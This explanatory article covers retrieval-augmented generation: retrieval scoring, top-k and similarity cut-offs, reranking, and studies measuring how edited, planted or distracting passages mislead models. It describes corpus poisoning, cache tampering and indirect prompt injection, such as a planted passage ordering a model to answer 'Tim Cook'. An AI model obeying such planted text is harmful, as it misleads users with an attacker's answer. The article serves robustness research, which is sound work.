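# Retrieval-augmented generation and model robustness: the number of passages, similarity cut-offs and manipulated text

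## How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a collection of documents. The collection, or corpus, may be Wikipedia, a company's internal files or a crawl of the web. A component called the retriever searches the corpus for text related to the question. The language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from the question and the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a system that searched Wikipedia. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that it did not acquire in training.

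### What a model learned and what it reads

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues call this parametric memory, and call the searchable index non-parametric memory. An answer from the parameters alone, known as a closed-book answer, can be out of date, comes without a source, and cannot draw on a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training on the missing material is one remedy, but Tang and colleagues point out that it requires access to the parameters, costs more as the data grow, and can weaken the model's existing abilities.

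A corpus is much easier to change than a model. Once someone replaces a document and the index is updated, the next prompt that retrieves the document contains the new text, while the model stays the same. This is the main attraction of RAG, but it also causes its security problem, because anyone who can write to the corpus can change the text the model receives.

Sometimes the retrieved passages and the model's parameters point to different answers. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, treat the final answer as a function of the retrieved text and the model's prior, which is how probable the model finds each answer before reading that text. They call this function an implicit arbitration that the model acquired in training, and they use the term to describe behaviour, not the internal mechanism. Following the passage is what the designer wanted when the prior is wrong and the passage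 is right, but it turns a correct answer into an error when the prior is right and the passage is wrong. The prompt contains no reliable label that distinguishes the two situations.

### Splitting, embedding and scoring

Before any question arrives, the system splits each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens (word fragments) per passage, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 400 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. According to *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025), a short passage stays on its subject, while a long one is more likely to contain the answer but includes more unrelated text.

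An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns every passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Training arranges the encoder so that texts of similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. The question gets a vector too, from the same encoder or from a partner trained alongside it. A common score for how well the two match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

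cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the question is (1, 2, 2), passage A is (2, 1, 2) and passage B is (6, 2, 3). The question and A both have length 3, and their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so A scores 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. B has length 7 and its dot product with the question is 6 + 4 + 6 = 16, so it scores 16/(3 × 7), or about 0.76, and ranks below A.

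Some retrievers leave out the division and rank by the dot product alone. Lewis and colleagues do this, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on RAG, does it by default. B would then rank above A, 16 to 8, only because its vector is longer. A threshold chosen for one kind of score therefore can't be applied to the other.

Passages can also be scored with BM25, an older formula that compares the words themselves and gives more weight to rare ones. It finds exact names and product codes well but misses paraphrases, so many systems run both BM25 and embedding searches and merge the results. Comparing a query with every vector is slow when there are millions of passages, so most indexes use an approximate search that occasionally misses a good match.

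### Selecting: top-k and the similarity cut-off

Scoring produces a ranked list of passages, and a selection rule determines how many of them go to the generator. Kartal and colleagues compare the two usual rules. Top-k selects the k highest-scoring passages, whatever their scores, while a similarity cut-off selects every passage that scores above a set value, however many there are.

OpenAI illustrates its search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three candidate sentences. The table applies both rules to the cosine scores in that example.

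| Sentence | Cosine score | Top-k, k = 2 | Cut-off at 0.50 | Cut-off at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 | 0.65 | passes | passes | passes |
| Names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon | 0.43 | passes | out | passes |
| Praises the taste of a moon cake | 0.28 | out | out | passes |

Only the first sentence answers the question, even though the two have no words in common. The moon cake sentence shares the most words with the question. The Armstrong sentence is on the right subject but gives no date. Top-k retrieval with k = 2 includes it, while a similarity cut-off of 0.50 excludes it.

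The rules differ more when the corpus has little relevant to the question. Suppose the best three scores are 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19. Top-k still returns two passages, both probably useless. The cut-off at 0.50 returns none, so the model has to answer without retrieved text or decline. If the corpus instead holds forty passages scoring above 0.50, the cut-off alone would return all forty.

Under top-k retrieval, an attacker's planted passage has to outscore all but k − 1 of the other passages to enter the prompt, and it then displaces a genuine one. Under a similarity cut-off, it only has to reach a fixed score, and the genuine passages above that score stay in the prompt.

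Designers can combine a top-k limit with a similarity threshold. According to OpenAI, returning fewer results saves tokens and time but may lower the quality of answers, and a higher threshold restricts the results to more relevant passages but may exclude some useful ones. By default, one version of the company's file-search tool returned at most 20 passages and used a minimum score of 0, according to its documentation. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, so that minimum removed nothing and the default amounted to top-k alone.

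### Reranking

An encoder computes a passage's embedding without having seen the question, which limits how finely the similarity score can distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's best candidates. Nogueira and Cho (2019) describe three stages in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*. A cheap method such as BM25 first fetches perhaps a thousand candidates. A language model then reads the question together with each candidate in turn and estimates the probability that the candidate is relevant. Finally, the top ten or fifty candidates go to the component that writes the answer.

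A reranker reads the question and passage together, so it can pick up connections that are lost when their vectors are computed separately. It must run once per candidate, which makes it impractical for a whole corpus. In systems with a reranker, top-k or the cut-off usually applies to the reranker's scores. These scores are on a different scale from cosine similarity, so a threshold tuned on cosine similarity does not carry over to them.

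### Building the prompt and generating

The system then assembles a prompt from an instruction, the selected passages and the question. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the generator, q the question, R(q, D) the set of passages retrieved from corpus D, and P the instruction. The instruction may tell the model to answer only from the passages, or allow it to give an answer that contradicts them.

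In one version of the 2020 system, Lewis and colleagues had the generator estimate the probability of an answer from each passage separately, then added up the estimates, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that passage. According to *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026), the standard method today joins the retrieved passages and the question into one text. The generator reads them together, so a single passage can affect how it uses all the others. The model also receives the designer's instruction and a stranger's web page in the same stream of tokens. Markers can show where a passage begins and ends, but they do not ensure that the model treats the passage only as information.

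In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the order of steps. In agentic RAG, search is a tool, and the model decides at run time whether to call it, what to look for and how often. Tang and colleagues stress that the stages remain the same. The difference is in when and how often they run. With repeated searches, no single setting determines how many passages reach the model.

### Who can write to the corpus

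Zou and colleagues name several people who could put text where a retriever will find it. A web author can publish a page that a crawler collects, a wiki editor can alter an article, and an insider can add a file to a company's private store. Someone with access to a cache, a saved copy of fetched pages or earlier search results, can also change the copy while the original page stays intact, so checking the original would not reveal the change.

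Attackers differ in what they can do and what they know. Tran and colleagues consider insert-only access realistic for public sources, meaning that an attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the rest of the database. Someone who tampers with a cache may have more power, because they may be able to replace legitimate text. An attacker with white-box access has the internals of a component, for instance because the system uses a publicly available retriever. Black-box access means working without those internals, but the term covers different amounts of access. The survey's black-box attacker can query the retriever and see the results, whereas the one in *PoisonedRAG* cannot query it.

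A corpus can also be unreliable without an attacker. Yang and colleagues list data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions of a document, scanning errors and outdated pages.

### Three kinds of harm

Distraction is the mildest case and does not require anyone to intend harm. A distractor is a passage that is related to the question but does not answer it, and that makes errors more likely, even though every statement in it may be true.

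A planted falsehood is a passage that asserts a wrong answer to a question. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage says Tim Cook has left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive. It reads like ordinary news, and the attack succeeds if the model accepts it as evidence.

A planted instruction can tell the model to output "Tim Cook" whenever somebody asks who runs OpenAI. This is called indirect prompt injection because the command comes through retrieved text rather than from the user. The attacker needs the model to follow the command, but the passage doesn't have to make a credible claim. Accurate passages can contradict a planted falsehood but don't counter a command, so the choice of defence depends partly on which one the attacker uses.

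### Measures and their controls

Six measures recur in the literature on these harms. Each is a share, and the denominators differ.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct answers when nobody has manipulated the passages | All test questions |
| Attack success rate | Answers that match the attacker's chosen answer | All targeted questions |
| Misleading rate | Answers that adopt the false answer of an edited passage | Questions the model answered correctly closed-book |
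| Miss rate | Planted passages that a filter lets through | All planted passages |
| False-positive rate | Honest passages that a filter removes | All honest passages |
| AUROC | Pairs of one planted and one honest passage in which the planted one gets the higher suspicion score (ties count half) | All such pairs |

Clean accuracy, which is accuracy without an attack, is the basic control for the other measures. A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and only its clean accuracy shows this. Clean accuracy must be compared with the closed-book score to show whether retrieval helped.

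Measuring an attack's effect requires running the same questions on a corpus without manipulated text, because a model can give the attacker's answer even without an attack, especially when that answer is a common misconception. If 12 of 100 targeted questions get the attacker's answer without an attack and 40 get it with one, the attack has added 28. The success rate also depends on how answers are matched. Zou and colleagues count a success when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, so a reply that mentions the false answer in order to reject it would also count.

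Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, a different work from the similarly named one by Yang and colleagues, define the misleading rate more narrowly. They first ask each question closed-book and keep the set K of questions that the model gets right. They then show the model a passage in which they have edited one assertion to support a specific wrong answer:

misleading rate = (questions in K answered with the false answer and without the correct one) / (questions in K)

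The closed-book step excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. A second control shows the model the same passage unedited, since the original text may also lead it to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues warn against subtracting the misleading rate from clean accuracy. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book and 900 correctly with unedited passages. If edited passages mislead it on 120 of the 600, its misleading rate is 20 per cent and its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. The difference of 70 percentage points is meaningless because the first rate is based on 600 questions and the second on 1,000. The set of questions answered correctly closed-book also varies from model to model, so two models' misleading rates are based on different questions.

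The last three measures concern filters that try to remove planted passages. A filter that removes everything has a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate is informative only together with the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate needs to be tested on a corpus with no planted text, for two reasons. First, most systems are not under attack most of the time, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent removes ten thousand passages from a corpus of a million genuine ones. Second, some filters judge passages by how well they agree with one another, and these filters can behave differently once planted passages outnumber genuine ones.

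Both error rates depend on the filter's operating point, which is the threshold at which the operator runs it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It does not show how many planted passages a filter misses at a tolerable false-positive rate. AUROC also depends on which honest passages are used for comparison. If the planted passages are machine-written and the honest ones come from an encyclopedia, a high AUROC may reflect a difference in style, and the filter could wrongly flag honest machine-written text.

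With these controls, an experiment can separate the questions where a retrieved passage corrected the model from those where it misled the model. The proportion of each can depend on the number of passages, the similarity cut-off, the instruction, and who can write to the corpus.

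## How a retrieved passage changes the answer

A retrieved passage can contradict the answer a model would have given on its own, which researchers call a conflict between memory and context. To study it, they usually choose the passages themselves instead of using a retriever. Any change in the answer then comes from the text, the instruction or the model's prior, rather than from what a search found.

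*ClashEval* (2024), an early test of conflicts between a model's prior and a retrieved passage, gave models passages containing altered values. Models adopted an altered value less often the further it lay from their own answer, and the higher the probability they had assigned to that answer. Across six datasets, the slope of this second relation ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, meaning that going from no confidence to full confidence lowered the share of answers that followed the passage by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of question.

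### One edited assertion, two instructions

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test on fifteen recent systems. The edited claim always supported a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. In their example, the city where an invented institute was founded is Northbridge in the clean passage and Southbridge in the edited one. They put the sentence with the answer at the beginning, middle or end of the passage and kept the documents in the same order.

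The prompt includes one of two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model must treat the documents as the primary source of truth and answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". Under the soft instruction, the model may use the documents but is told to "prefer your own knowledge" where they conflict with well-known facts. Each question has twelve prompts, from two versions of the passage, two instructions and three positions, plus a closed-book prompt.

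In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered Tomb Raider both closed-book and with the clean passage. When given the edited passage, which supported Uncharted, it kept Tomb Raider under the soft instruction but switched to Uncharted under the strict one. Zhou and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such switches happen.

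For that they use the misleading rate, the share of correct closed-book answers that give way to the false one, calculated separately for each instruction and position. The systems were seven models offered through commercial interfaces (API models), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The questions came from three general datasets and from medical examinations in English and Chinese. Averaging over the three positions gives these misleading rates, in per cent, with the strict instruction first and the soft one second:

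| Questions | API models | Open models | Search agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA-RC (trivia) | 21.9 / 9.8 | 37.0 / 24.5 | 48.0 / 37.6 |
| HotpotQA (facts to be combined) | 25.5 / 12.2 | 42.7 / 25.3 | 49.9 / 40.0 |
| SearchQA (search-engine text) | 18.8 / 8.5 | 35.4 / 22.6 | 45.5 / 35.5 |
| MedQA, English | 24.0 / 11.1 | 40.3 / 23.4 | 49.9 / 40.1 |
| MedQA, Chinese | 23.1 / 10.8 | 44.9 / 26.7 | 51.1 / 41.8 |

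The strict instruction produced the higher rate for every system on every dataset, as expected, since it asks for this behaviour. Changing one clause in the prompt roughly halved the rate for API models, but even when the prompt allowed them to overrule the passage, they gave up about one in ten answers that they had right.

Deferring to the passages also did little to improve accuracy when the passages were correct. On TriviaQA-RC, clean accuracy under the two instructions differed by half a percentage point or less in each of the three groups. The search agents on the Chinese medical questions were an exception, with 83.8 per cent accuracy under the strict instruction and 78.4 per cent under the soft one.

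The gap between the instructions doesn't seem to depend on their exact wording. Zhou and colleagues tested two paraphrases of each instruction on two models, and the gap was 10.8 to 11.6 points for one model and 7.8 to 9.3 for the other. Human annotators checked 1,000 edited passages and found that 88.1 per cent were fluent, supported the false answer and didn't mention the correct one. Keeping only those passages widened the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

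### Where the false answer stands

The position of the false answer had a smaller effect. On average across the fifteen systems, it misled models most often at the end of the passage and least often in the middle. With the strict instruction on TriviaQA-RC, the rates were 37.0 per cent at the end, 31.4 at the beginning and 30.3 in the middle. The other two general datasets showed the same order, though not every model followed it.

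A paired check on 300 questions supports only part of that order. Under the strict instruction, the end position exceeded the middle by 10.9 points for one model and 9.6 for the other, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The difference between the beginning and the middle could be due to chance, as could all the position differences under the soft instruction. These results suggest that a false statement late in the passage is somewhat more dangerous when the prompt tells the model to defer to the passage. They do not support a general rule about the middle of a passage.

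In a second experiment with two small models, Zhou and colleagues moved the whole edited passage to different places among other passages. Misleading rates were highest when it came last. Under the strict instruction, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 11.6 points higher with the edited passage last than with it first, a clear difference. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was 3.8 points and uncertain.

### Why search agents fared worst

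The edited passages misled the four search agents most. Under the soft instruction on TriviaQA-RC, the agents adopted the false answer in 37.6 per cent of cases, about as often as the open models did under the strict instruction. Changing the instruction affected the agents less than it affected the open models, but this does not show robustness, because the agents' rates were high under both instructions.

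On the English medical questions, the agents had higher misleading rates than the open models, even though they averaged more correct closed-book answers (633 out of 1,000, compared with 591). Weaker knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded the agents for using search results in an environment where the results were mostly right, so they learned to rely on them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the agents differ from the other models in more than their training method, each system's rate is based on a different set of questions, and Zhou and colleagues switched off live search, so the agents couldn't look for a second source.

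A fair test would compare the same model before and after such training, with identical prompts. *EchoSpec* (2026), which tests search agents against repeated paraphrases of a false claim, comes closer by comparing the agent Search-R1 with ordinary Qwen2.5 models on the same corpus. But the ordinary models get a prompt that permits them to abstain, while Search-R1 gets its official prompt, so the models still differ in both training and instructions.

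### Harmful override and useful correction

A high misleading rate could be acceptable if deferring to passages also corrected more of the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues examined this in a separate audit of 500 trivia questions with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, both compressed to four bits per parameter. They split each model's questions into those it answered correctly closed-book and those it didn't. On the first set they measured harmful override, which is the misleading rate averaged over positions. On the second they measured useful correction, the share of questions the model answered correctly once it had a clean passage.

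| Model and measure | Questions | Soft | Strict | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful override | 338 | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B, useful correction | 162 | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful override | 259 | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, useful correction | 241 | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

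Clean passages corrected about seven in ten of the models' errors, which is the purpose of RAG, and the soft instruction preserved nearly all of this benefit. Strict deference might correct slightly more errors, but given the intervals, a gain above about two points looks unlikely. With clean passages, the false answer almost never appeared (in at most 0.3 per cent of outputs), so the override was caused by the edit rather than by an existing tendency of the model.

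The audit also gives reason for caution about any single rate. Llama-3-8B's average misleading rate under the strict instruction was 38.3 per cent in the main experiment and 64.5 per cent in the audit, which used different questions, shorter passages and a compressed model. The gap between instructions changed much less, from 12.3 to 14.0 percentage points. Comparisons within one set-up seem more likely than absolute rates to hold in another.

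### Counting the edited passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) varied how many passages contained a false statement. Its system, small enough for a laptop, gave a compressed Llama 3.1 8B the top three passages from FEVER, a collection of evidence for checking facts. The attacker rewrote passages after retrieval, for instance in a cache, and didn't influence which passages the retriever selected. Simple rules replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a negation, and only one assertion changed in the main experiment.

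The main measure is the share of previously correct answers that became incorrect after the edits.

| Edited passages out of three | Correct answers lost | 95% interval | Answers repeating an inserted falsehood | Answers that abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0 to 47.6 | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1 to 66.5 | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5 to 92.0 | 15.2% | 62.9% |

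The 72.0 per cent isn't comparable with the misleading rates above, because it counts all lost answers, and many of those were refusals. The prompt allowed the model to reply that it had too little information, whereas the strict instruction used by Zhou and colleagues required an answer. When all three passages were edited, the model repeated the falsehood less often and abstained more.

The model sometimes repeated the falsehood even when it abstained. Of the answers that repeated an inserted value, 57.6 per cent also included an abstention. An operator who counts refusals as successful resistance would miss these false statements.

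Fasolino added three controls, each with 147 runs. Without any passages, the model answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly. With clean retrieved passages, it answered 77.6 per cent correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained every time. When asked which team the American football player Kaepernick had played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but reported insufficient information when the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer.

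This happened because the prompt instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to state that it lacked information. The model followed this instruction completely, so nothing it had learned in training could override an edited passage. The closed-book runs had to use a different instruction, so their six-point advantage over clean retrieval isn't an exact measure of the harm done by retrieval. The questions were also about famous people and places. On a company's internal files, the closed-book score would be far lower and retrieval would help more.

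### What the withdrawn results teach

The figures above replace those from an earlier version of the study, and Fasolino withdrew several of that version's claims. The original program calculated the number of edited passages from the requested share p as max(1, ⌊kp⌋), where the brackets round down. With k = 3 and p = 0, the result is 1, so the supposed baseline without an attack contained one edited passage in each prompt.

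At that baseline, 14 answers went from right to wrong between the clean and the edited run, and only one went from wrong to right. Random variation in a model's output should change answers in both directions, so the imbalance suggested another cause. When the new program compared two truly identical prompts, only one pair of answers differed in correctness. Without a working zero condition in an attack experiment, researchers can mistake part of the attack's effect for noise, or noise for an effect.

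A second problem was that the program often made fewer edits than it was set to make. The number rule, for example, cannot change a sentence that contains no number. When the program was set to edit all three passages, it did so in 6 per cent of cases with the number rule, 29 per cent with the name rule and 37 per cent with the negation rule. The earlier ranking of the rules by strength had therefore compared different amounts of editing, and Fasolino withdrew it without replacing it. The new results count only the edits the program made.

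That repair also means that the cases with zero, one, two and three edits contain different mixtures of questions, since some passages offer more to edit than others. The model abstained in 31.3 per cent of the cases where no edit was possible, against 12.2 per cent of the ordinary runs with clean passages, although it saw unaltered text in both, which suggests that the questions differed. Part of the rise from 35.7 to 72.0 per cent may therefore come from the questions and not from the extra edits.

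The sample is also small. The test set has 49 entries but only 37 distinct questions, which is why the interval for three edits runs from 51.5 to 92.0. Fasolino calculated the intervals by resampling the 37 questions, so the 1,911 generated answers aren't treated as independent observations. The advice to retrieve more passages was also dropped, because the experiment kept k fixed at three and never tested it.

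### Helpful and harmful documents in one context

Real searches often return accurate and inaccurate documents together. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using health questions from two public test collections, one on COVID-19 and one on general treatments such as zinc in pregnancy. Assessors had labelled documents in these collections as helpful or harmful according to whether they agreed with the medical consensus. The researchers added machine-written documents designed to mislead, and counted how often the response was correct.

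With a single document in the prompt and a neutrally worded question, GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer at these rates:

| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Machine rewrite of a harmful document | 60.7% | 86.0% |
| Machine-written from scratch to support the wrong answer | 4.4% | 19.2% |

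Five other models followed the same broad pattern. The model resisted harmful text better on the COVID-19 collection than on the other, even though its closed-book scores on the two were close. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained models specifically against pandemic misinformation. Firmer priors would make models more resistant, in line with the *ClashEval* result, but the two collections also contain different documents.

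Adding an accurate document to a misleading one only partly restored accuracy. In a test on general health where the user's wording already leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5 per cent of the time with no documents and 1.7 per cent of the time with only a document written from scratch to mislead. Adding an accurate document raised the latter figure to 39.1 per cent when it came first and 45.0 per cent when it came second, so the order made little difference.

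In larger pools, the majority of segments strongly influenced the answer, but the quality of the false text also mattered. With eight helpful segments and two misleading ones, accuracy was often at or near 100 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it fell to 4.35 per cent on general health when the eight misleading segments came from documents written from scratch, again with favourable wording. Rewrites of harmful documents lowered accuracy far less, and the model still scored 93.76 per cent on COVID-19 questions against eight of them.

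The researchers also let a reranker fill the ten places from a mixed collection. Misleading machine-written segments took more than nine of the places on average, and accuracy with neutral questions dropped to 24.9 per cent on COVID-19 and 13.0 per cent on general health. However, misleading machine-written documents made up nearly four fifths of the collection before ranking, outnumbering helpful ones six to one. The test was therefore severe, and its results do not estimate what a typical search returns.

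How the user phrased a question also affected accuracy. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5 per cent of the general health questions correctly when the wording presupposed the right answer, and 66.7 per cent when it presupposed the wrong one. A helpful document raised these figures to 97.4 and 93.0 per cent, nearly closing the gap.

All these figures come from 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 general ones. The published intervals are narrow, and they match what one would get by treating every response as independent, although many responses concern the same question. A calculation that accounted for this would still support the large differences, but it might not support differences of a few points.

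### Instruction or persuasion

A model may abandon a correct answer because the passage is convincing or because the prompt requires it to defer to the passage. Fasolino's irrelevant passages are the clearest evidence for the role of the instruction. They made no claim about the question, so they could not have persuaded the model, yet it still did not give answers that it plainly had. There was no control in which the model received the same passages but was allowed to answer from memory, so some of the effect could come from the mere presence of unrelated text.

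In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same manipulated passages with different prompts. The model answered 63.0 per cent of questions correctly with the standard prompt, and 73.5 per cent with a prompt that told it to use the passage but override it where it conflicted with established facts. The gain was about 20 points where the manipulation had swapped a name or introduced a contradiction, but close to zero for altered dates and distractors, perhaps because the model has few established facts to check these against.

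The closed-book score on these questions was only 44.7 per cent, so even the manipulated passages, which often still contained other clues to the answer, helped on balance. In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues supplied only a common misconception as the retrieved text, and accuracy under the standard prompt was 15.0 per cent. They ran no closed-book control for that test, so it is unclear how many of the errors the model would have made without it.

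The task can matter as much as the explicit instruction. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. One misleading document raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0 to 54.7 per cent on average. Yet when asked to check these documents, five models with search access, including the three used in the open-source agents, had classified every one as misleading.

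Still, the instruction can't account for everything. Zhou and colleagues' misleading rates give a rough estimate of its share. On TriviaQA-RC, switching from the strict to the soft instruction cut the rate by more than half for the API models, a third for the open models and about a fifth for the search agents. The rest remained even though the soft instruction explicitly allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge.

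Differences between texts also had large effects when the researchers did not change the instruction. In the health study, the two kinds of machine-written document in the table both supported the wrong answer, but GPT-4.1 was right 60.7 per cent of the time with one and 4.4 per cent with the other. Zhu and colleagues kept the false conclusion the same and varied the authority of the institution named in the document and the style of the writing, from research paper to social media post. Both substantially affected how often agents adopted the conclusion. The document's rank in the search results had little effect, with an average adoption rate of 66.2 per cent at the front of the list and 64.5 per cent at the back.

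However, measurements of persuasiveness depend on the instruction in the prompt. *MillStone* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison by Wan and co-authors in which relevance to the topic did the most to make evidence convincing to models, but argues that the prompts in such work may have biased the responses. A feature that looks persuasive when the prompt demands deference might matter less under a neutral prompt. Testing this would require an experiment that pairs each of several instructions with each of several styles of false text, on the same questions.

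Better instructions also don't reliably teach a model when to decline to answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement among retrieved documents, without considering the model's own memory. They scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of necessary refusals the model made, and has a maximum of 1. Four untuned models scored at most 0.429 with prompts of 40, 195 and 1,965 words. After training on examples that judge each document before answering, all four scored at least 0.826 with every prompt.

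Making a model more sceptical of retrieved passages can also make it less accurate when those passages are clean. Chen and colleagues tried a longer procedure that makes the model compare its own answer with the passage step by step. This raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent on manipulated passages but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.2 per cent on clean ones.

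## How the number of passages affects accuracy without an attack

Increasing k, the number of retrieved passages, makes it more likely that a passage with the answer reaches the generator, but it also lets in more distractors, even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. Researchers measure these effects with recall and precision. For questions that one passage can answer, recall at k is the share of questions for which the top k passages include an answer. Precision at k is the share of those k passages that are relevant. As k grows, recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

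A simple identity shows how this affects accuracy. Let r(k) be the recall, a(k) the model's accuracy when the answer is among the passages, and m(k) its accuracy when the answer is missing and the model has to rely on memory or a guess. Then

accuracy(k) = r(k) · a(k) + (1 − r(k)) · m(k)

Suppose recall is 70 per cent with 5 passages, 85 with 20 and 88 with 40. Suppose also that distractors lower a, the accuracy when the retrieved passages contain the answer, from 80 per cent to 75 and then 66, and lower m, the accuracy when they don't, from 20 per cent to 15 and then 12. Overall accuracy is then 62 per cent with 5 passages, 66 with 20 and just under 60 with 40. The number of passages that gives the highest accuracy depends on how soon the retriever's recall levels off and how much distractors reduce the generator's accuracy.

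### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, giving them a growing number of retrieved passages. When the passages came from e5, an embedding model, every model's accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply or levelled off. With the other retriever, BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped a little. The top 40 passages included an answer for 90 per cent of the questions with e5 and 73 per cent with BM25.

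One reason the better retriever produced the worse decline is that a good retriever tends to find the answer early, so later passages add little except noise. Another is that its mistakes are more misleading, which Jin and colleagues tested separately. They combined one passage containing the answer with a growing number that didn't, drawn from retrievers of different strength or at random. Passages that score highly without answering the question are known as hard negatives. Accuracy generally fell as these were added, and those from e5 reduced it more than those from BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard negatives.

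*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small systems. Its own retriever worked best with one or two documents, and ColBERT, another strong retriever, worked best with about three. With BM25, accuracy was still improving at five. The paper suggests that the ratio of useful to useless text explains the pattern, but it does not test this separately.

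Jin and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They put the highest-scoring passages at the two ends of the list and the weakest in the middle, because models at the time tended to neglect the middle of a long prompt. This order made almost no difference with few passages but helped consistently with many, at least for the two smaller models they tested.

### Scoring a passage's power to distract

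Some irrelevant passages are harmless and others are not, so a count of them says little. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure the difference. They show a model one irrelevant passage and tell it to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly attempt an answer. Calculating the score takes little compute, because the program only reads the probability of a refusal and doesn't generate text. A model that ignored the passage and answered from memory would also get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for the same question equally, so they use the score to rank passages within a question. However, their next experiment applies the same thresholds to all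 questions, calling a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2.

In that experiment they placed the right passage and a distractor in the same prompt. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, in per cent, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
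| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points across all seven models. Both kinds of distractor lengthen the prompt, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The scores also correlated strongly between models, which means that mostly the same passages distract all of them.

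In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

After reranking, the irrelevant passages in the top five had a higher average distracting effect than those in the original top five. This fits the earlier finding about strong retrievers. Reranking also moves relevant passages up, so this doesn't make it harmful overall.

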